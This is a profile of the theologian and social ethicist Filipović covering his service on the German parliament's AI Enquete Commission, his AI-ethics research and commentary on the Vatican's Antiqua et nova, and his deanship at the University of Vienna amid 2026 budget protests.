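In September 2018 the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU group in the German parliament nominated Filipović to the Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence. An Enquete Commission is a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a subject and make recommendations. This one had 19 of each. It was due to report after the summer recess of 2020, so that parliament could take the first steps before the next election.

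When he was appointed, Filipović said that algorithms and self-learning systems need ethical scrutiny if they influence public communication. He also expected AI to bring social, economic and cultural change and named freedom, the common good, justice and ecological values as the standards for shaping it, the Hochschule für Philosophie München reported.

Few politicians would reject any of these standards, but the standards can conflict. If a platform ranks news by what each user likes to read, users can follow their own interests. But they may end up with few topics in common, which makes it harder for them to work out what is in the general interest. A rule that showed everyone the same headlines would reduce that problem but somewhat restrict freedom. Filipović did not say in his statement which standard should take priority in such cases.

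He served on the commission until 2020. Its report was the joint work of 38 people, so its recommendations on ethics and the media cannot be attributed to him personally. Since moving to Vienna, he has published on AI under his own name.

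## What has he done and argued in Vienna?

In February 2021 Filipović moved from the Jesuits' philosophy school to the University of Vienna's Faculty of Catholic Theology, where he heads the department of social ethics. He probably succeeded the social ethicist Ingeborg Gabriel, now professor emerita, although the university's notice of his appointment, *Neubesetzung des Lehrstuhls Christliche Sozialethik ab 2021*, doesn't name a predecessor.

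The Vienna chair covers much more than the one in Munich. Besides basic research in ethics, his department works on technology and society, media ethics, political ethics, peace ethics and business ethics, according to the University of Vienna's *Research*. When he arrived, Filipović told the University of Vienna that he wanted to raise the level of discourse in society through constructive criticism, for instance of how the media communicate.

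The move changed his teaching more than his interests. In Munich he had offered part-time courses to people working in the media. In Vienna he teaches the standard subjects of a theology faculty, including the church's social documents and principles, human rights and political ethics. The University of Vienna's *Vorlesungen und Prüfungstermine* also lists a lecture on media ethics every winter from 2022 to 2024, and seminars in 2024 on the ethics of Netflix, gaming and TikTok and on AI and democracy. Climate change was a newer subject for him. He lectured on climate justice and religion in the winter of 2023 and published a book on it with his colleague Johann Pock in 2026.

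He has kept his ties to the church in Germany as a member of the Central Committee of German Catholics (ZdK), which represents lay Catholics in public life.

### What AI does to a university

From April to December 2022, Filipović and Noreen van Elk led a project on AI in higher education, funded by Germany's research ministry. Most ethical debate about educational software focuses on data protection and fairness. The team thought this was too narrow, because such software rests on an idea of what education is and can change that idea.

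To find out whether it does, they planned to reconstruct older ideas of the university, analyse AI systems intended for universities, and interview experts and groups of students. According to the University of Vienna, they concluded that AI shifts the understanding of education towards more individual and self-directed learning.

Even if a program that chooses each student's next exercise protects their data and treats every group fairly, students may spend less time arguing with one another in seminars. Whether that is a loss depends on what a university is for. Filipović has a reason to think it is, since he follows Dewey in holding that people develop their abilities only in rich association with others.

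The evidence is fairly thin, though. The team's 2025 article is an exploratory study based on interviews with experts from German-speaking universities, which can show what those experts expect but not how students' learning has changed. The project also ended only a month after ChatGPT was released, so most of the experts were probably thinking of older systems.

### Governing with AI

Filipović gave his inaugural lecture on 19 January 2023, almost two years after his appointment. Its title, given in the University of Vienna's *Einladung zur Antrittsvorlesung* (2023), translates as "Artificial intelligence as a means of politics?", and its subtitle describes a social-ethical perspective on the technological future of democracy. According to the university, the lecture was part of a series on democracy and the digital revolution that the Department of Contemporary History organised with the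 city and the Austrian Academy of Sciences.

Politicians usually discuss AI as something to regulate, as the Enquete Commission did, but AI as a means of politics is something they use to govern. A ministry might, for example, have AI summarise ten thousand comments on a draft law. That could help people whose comments used to go unread, or it could give officials an excuse to stop reading comments. The invitation doesn't include Filipović's answer, but Dewey's test of free communication would require the ministry to check whose objections the summary omits and let those people complain.

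His two-page assessment of ChatGPT, *Künstliche Konkurrenz?* ("Artificial Competition?"), appeared in the Catholic monthly *Herder-Korrespondenz* in March 2023. Its catalogue entry lists journalism, judgement, verifiability and objectivity among its subjects, so he seems to have approached the chatbot mainly as a media ethicist. In 2016 he had worried about witnesses who publish without an editor. A chatbot makes that problem harder, because its text can read like an edited report even though nobody witnessed the events or checked the facts.

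### The Vatican's note on AI

Filipović spent spring 2025 in Silicon Valley as a visiting scholar at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. According to PhilPeople, when the cardinals elected an American pope, Leo XIV, that May, he wrote about the election and AI with Anna Puzio, who was then at Berkeley. He also published a commentary on *Antiqua et nova* ("old and new"), a doctrinal note on AI that two Vatican departments had issued in January.

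The note compares human intelligence with the machine's simulation of it. According to the note, human beings are spiritual, thinking, bodily and relational, only they can understand and reflect on reality as a whole, and they are moral agents because they are free. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), Filipović praises this view because it doesn't reduce people to reason or treat them as isolated individuals.

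Then he asks whether anyone can describe bodies and relationships without technology. In his view, people are always entangled with technologies that shape how they understand reality. They approach the true and the good only with tools and cannot view the world from a non-technical position. He thinks the note overlooks this because it is so focused on distinguishing the human from the technical. He admits that the objection isn't especially compelling, since the note is not hostile to technology.

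Filipović develops the idea further by arguing that if human beings are relational, and truth is too, then relationships with machines can also help people understand what is true. These relationships differ in kind from those between people, but they still change how people see themselves and the world, and he sees ChatGPT as only the beginning. He concludes that ethicists and designers have to ask which relationships matter, in what way, and how to design the machines accordingly.

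This argument moves quickly from tools to relationships. A telescope helps an astronomer find out what is true, but few people would say she has a relationship with it. Chatbots are a better case because they answer, and people confide in them. Filipović would need to explain what makes a connection with a machine a relationship in the sense relevant to the note, but he says only that the two kinds differ.

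Andrea Tornielli, the Vatican's editorial director, had a different emphasis in *AI*, written for the Vatican newspaper three months before Filipović's commentary. He argued that AI is a tool that performs tasks and cannot think, and that attributing human characteristics to it is misleading (Tornielli, 2025). The two positions are partly compatible. Tornielli was describing what AI is, and Filipović how it affects the people who use it, which it can do without being able to think. Filipović also calls AI a tool that people can use well or badly. But someone who considers only Tornielli's description may not notice that AI can change the people who use it.

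### Who should control AI?

Filipović's main complaint about the note is political. The note calls for rules at every level of society and states that a few powerful companies control the main uses of AI. But it doesn't discuss global regulation, even in the part on warfare, or explain how to get from ethical principles to the design of technology and institutions. He had already made this criticism in a shorter German version in March 2025, which katholisch.at's *Wiener Sozialethiker* reported. He asks how people can democratise AI and make it a public good, because he thinks it can really promote the common good worldwide only then.

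He doesn't answer this question in the commentary either. The ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger is more concrete. According to the University of Lucerne's *Analysis of Leo XIV's Encyclical*, he proposes global regulation based on human rights and an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the United Nations to enforce it. Such an agency would limit what companies may do, but it wouldn't by itself make AI a public good, because the same few companies could obey the rules and still own the systems.

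In a 2023 handbook chapter on "corporate digital responsibility", Filipović examined whether and how far organisations can be held accountable for what they do with digital technology, according to PhilPeople. He was also a partner in the management consultancy dimension2 economics & philosophy until 2025. In December 2025, he and Puzio organised an event on politics, religion and "AI capitalism" in the work of the technology investor Peter Thiel, according to the University of Vienna.

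On 3 December 2026, Filipović gave a talk in Vienna on *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical. Kathpress' *Marterbauer* reports that he welcomed the pope's decision to make justice a social principle in its own right, alongside human dignity, the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity and solidarity. Gabriel, in a work of the same name, also treats the encyclical as a substantial addition to Catholic social doctrine.

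Filipović concluded that a just society has to increase people's chances to participate and ensure that land, water, air, data, algorithms and patents serve the common good. Raising average wealth, he said, does not make a society just. This principle gives lawmakers a reason to restrict private control of AI, but how they should do so is less clear, because data differ from land. Any number of researchers can use the same hospital records without excluding each other, as farmers sharing a field would, yet the patients may object to all of this use. The difficult question is often who may decide how data are used, and the principle alone doesn't answer it.

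In the discussion afterwards, he said the church could offer a forum for future generations, who will suffer most from climate change and have no voice today. Such a forum would give people not yet born a place in James's ethics of demands.

### Participation with and against AI

*Bildung und Medien* (2026), an article in the Catholic journal *Communio*, updates his oldest theme, participatory justice. Algorithms now help determine what people notice, who is visible and what counts as relevant, so access alone is no longer enough for someone to take part in society. People must also be able to understand, criticise and help shape this algorithmic order, which is why the subtitle refers to participation "with and against" AI.

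The hairdresser in his 2007 article could not get online. Today she presumably has a smartphone, but she can read the news on it without knowing why she sees one story and not another, or which stories she never sees.

Filipović also goes beyond his earlier call for media competence. He now discusses the power of AI providers, and argues that technology is not neutral and that people must secure participation and freedom by social rather than technical means. This is an improvement, because understanding a system doesn't give anyone control over it. The hairdresser could take a course on ranking algorithms without changing her news feed. To help shape it, she would need rights against the provider, or representatives who could negotiate with it.

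Filipović was the last of four authors on *Welfare models and AI regulation* (Fel, Kozak and colleagues, 2025), a survey of university students in the United Kingdom and Poland. He and his co-authors expected students' preferences for AI regulation to reflect the kind of welfare state they live in. They used the typology of the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, who groups welfare states by how they divide responsibility among the state, the market and the family. In a liberal regime such as the British one, the state provides relatively little and leaves much to individuals and the market. Poland is usually classed as post-socialist, a type that researchers added later.

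The British students favoured decentralised, individualistic regulation, while the Polish students favoured a more balanced approach. The students' age also affected what role they wanted the state to play. Fel and colleagues consider the difference between the countries consistent with the two welfare models.

The result is also consistent with other explanations. Poland, unlike Britain, is in the European Union and subject to its AI law, and the two countries differ in their political history and in how much people trust the state. A survey of only two countries can't separate these influences. Students are also younger and better educated than most of the people the rules would affect. The result is still a useful warning for Filipović's own project, since people who all want AI to serve the common good may disagree about whether the state should make sure it does.

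### The essays of 2026

Filipović collected his essays in *Pragmatismus, Gerechtigkeit, Technikethik* ("Pragmatism, Justice, Ethics of Technology"), a 262-page book. At least two chapters reprint older work, namely the 2009 study of democracy and social cohesion and the 2022 article on the primacy of practice.

The book takes up the three themes of the title in turn, and they fit together reasonably well. Pragmatism is the method, and the ethicist uses participatory justice to decide what to look for. Filipović now applies both to technology, in a chapter on the ethical and social consequences of AI.

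One of the essays on justice listed by the University of Vienna is about how having a share in society relates to contributing to it. AI is a good example of how the two can diverge. Someone who uses a free chatbot shares in its benefits and may contribute data to improve it, but she has no say in what the company does with either.

The link between pragmatism and technology is less obvious and runs through two chapters on the human person. One is on the principle that society exists for the sake of persons, and the other is on technology in the work of the Catholic philosopher Romano Guardini. A doctrine of the person can easily become the kind of fixed account of human nature that pragmatists reject. Filipović's commentary on the Vatican note suggests how he might avoid this. If people become who they are through their relationships, including those with their tools, then no one can give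 a final account of what a person is before considering those tools.

In the same year he published *Grundbegriffe der Medienethik* ("Basic Concepts of Media Ethics"), a 442-page textbook that he edited with Annika Franzetti, his co-author on entertainment, and S. Endres. He wrote the chapters on ethics and morality and on applied ethics, which he describes as ethics aimed at solving problems.

### Dean of a faculty with several theologies

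Filipović became vice dean in 2022 and succeeded Andrea Lehner-Hartmann as dean in October 2026. He wants to develop the faculty into a platform for Catholic theology, other theologies, philosophy and research on religion. The faculty already includes Catholic, Orthodox and Islamic theology and religious studies, and an Islamic theologian, Zekirija Sejdini, joined the new leadership team as deputy head of a study programme, Kathpress reports. Filipović also plans to strengthen doctoral training, raise more outside funding and do more public work on interreligious dialogue, peace, solidarity and human dignity.

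In his first speech as dean, on 15 October, he described a society that is becoming more secular while religion returns "explosively". He said the faculty should respond by cooperating more, including with the separate Protestant faculty, rather than retreat. Kathpress' *Theologin* quotes him as calling the faculty's basis in constitutional law and in the law on church and state a "backbone" and "reliable foundation". In Austria, a treaty with the Holy See protects the Catholic theology faculties at state universities.

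That protection is a good reason to keep Catholic theology at the centre, particularly when money is short. It also makes the partners unequal, because only one of them has the guarantee the platform depends on. One test, based on Filipović's own idea of participation, is whether Muslim and Orthodox scholars can help decide what the faculty teaches and whom it hires, or can only use its rooms. Sejdini's post is a first step towards that kind of participation.

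Within weeks, money became the more urgent problem. The law required the government to decide by the end of October how much the public universities would receive from 2028 to 2030. The universities said they needed 18 billion euros just to keep up with inflation, but the science minister had already ruled that out, according to trend's *Erneut Proteste gegen Kürzungen beim Uni-Budget* (2026). The universities' association feared cuts of about a billion euros by 2030.

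On 22 October Filipović joined a demonstration in Vienna with colleagues and students from both theology faculties. *Proteste gegen Sparkurs an Unis* (Bayer, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people took part and that the government presented the budget as a success. Filipović told the Catholic news agency Kathpress, in *Theologie-Dekan zu Uni-Budget*, that the present political situation calls for more education and that cuts are very counterproductive. He feared that the faculty would be unable to keep its staff, which would mean less research, less supervision and worse teaching. A dean can be expected to defend his budget, but Filipović had been arguing since 2007 that people need education to take part in society.

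Six weeks later, Filipović spoke about justice and the encyclical at an event where the finance minister, Markus Marterbauer, was on the panel. Marterbauer agreed that justice means more than redistribution. He also defended the budget, saying that it contained painful cuts but had expanded some services for families. He added that not everything is possible in political negotiations.
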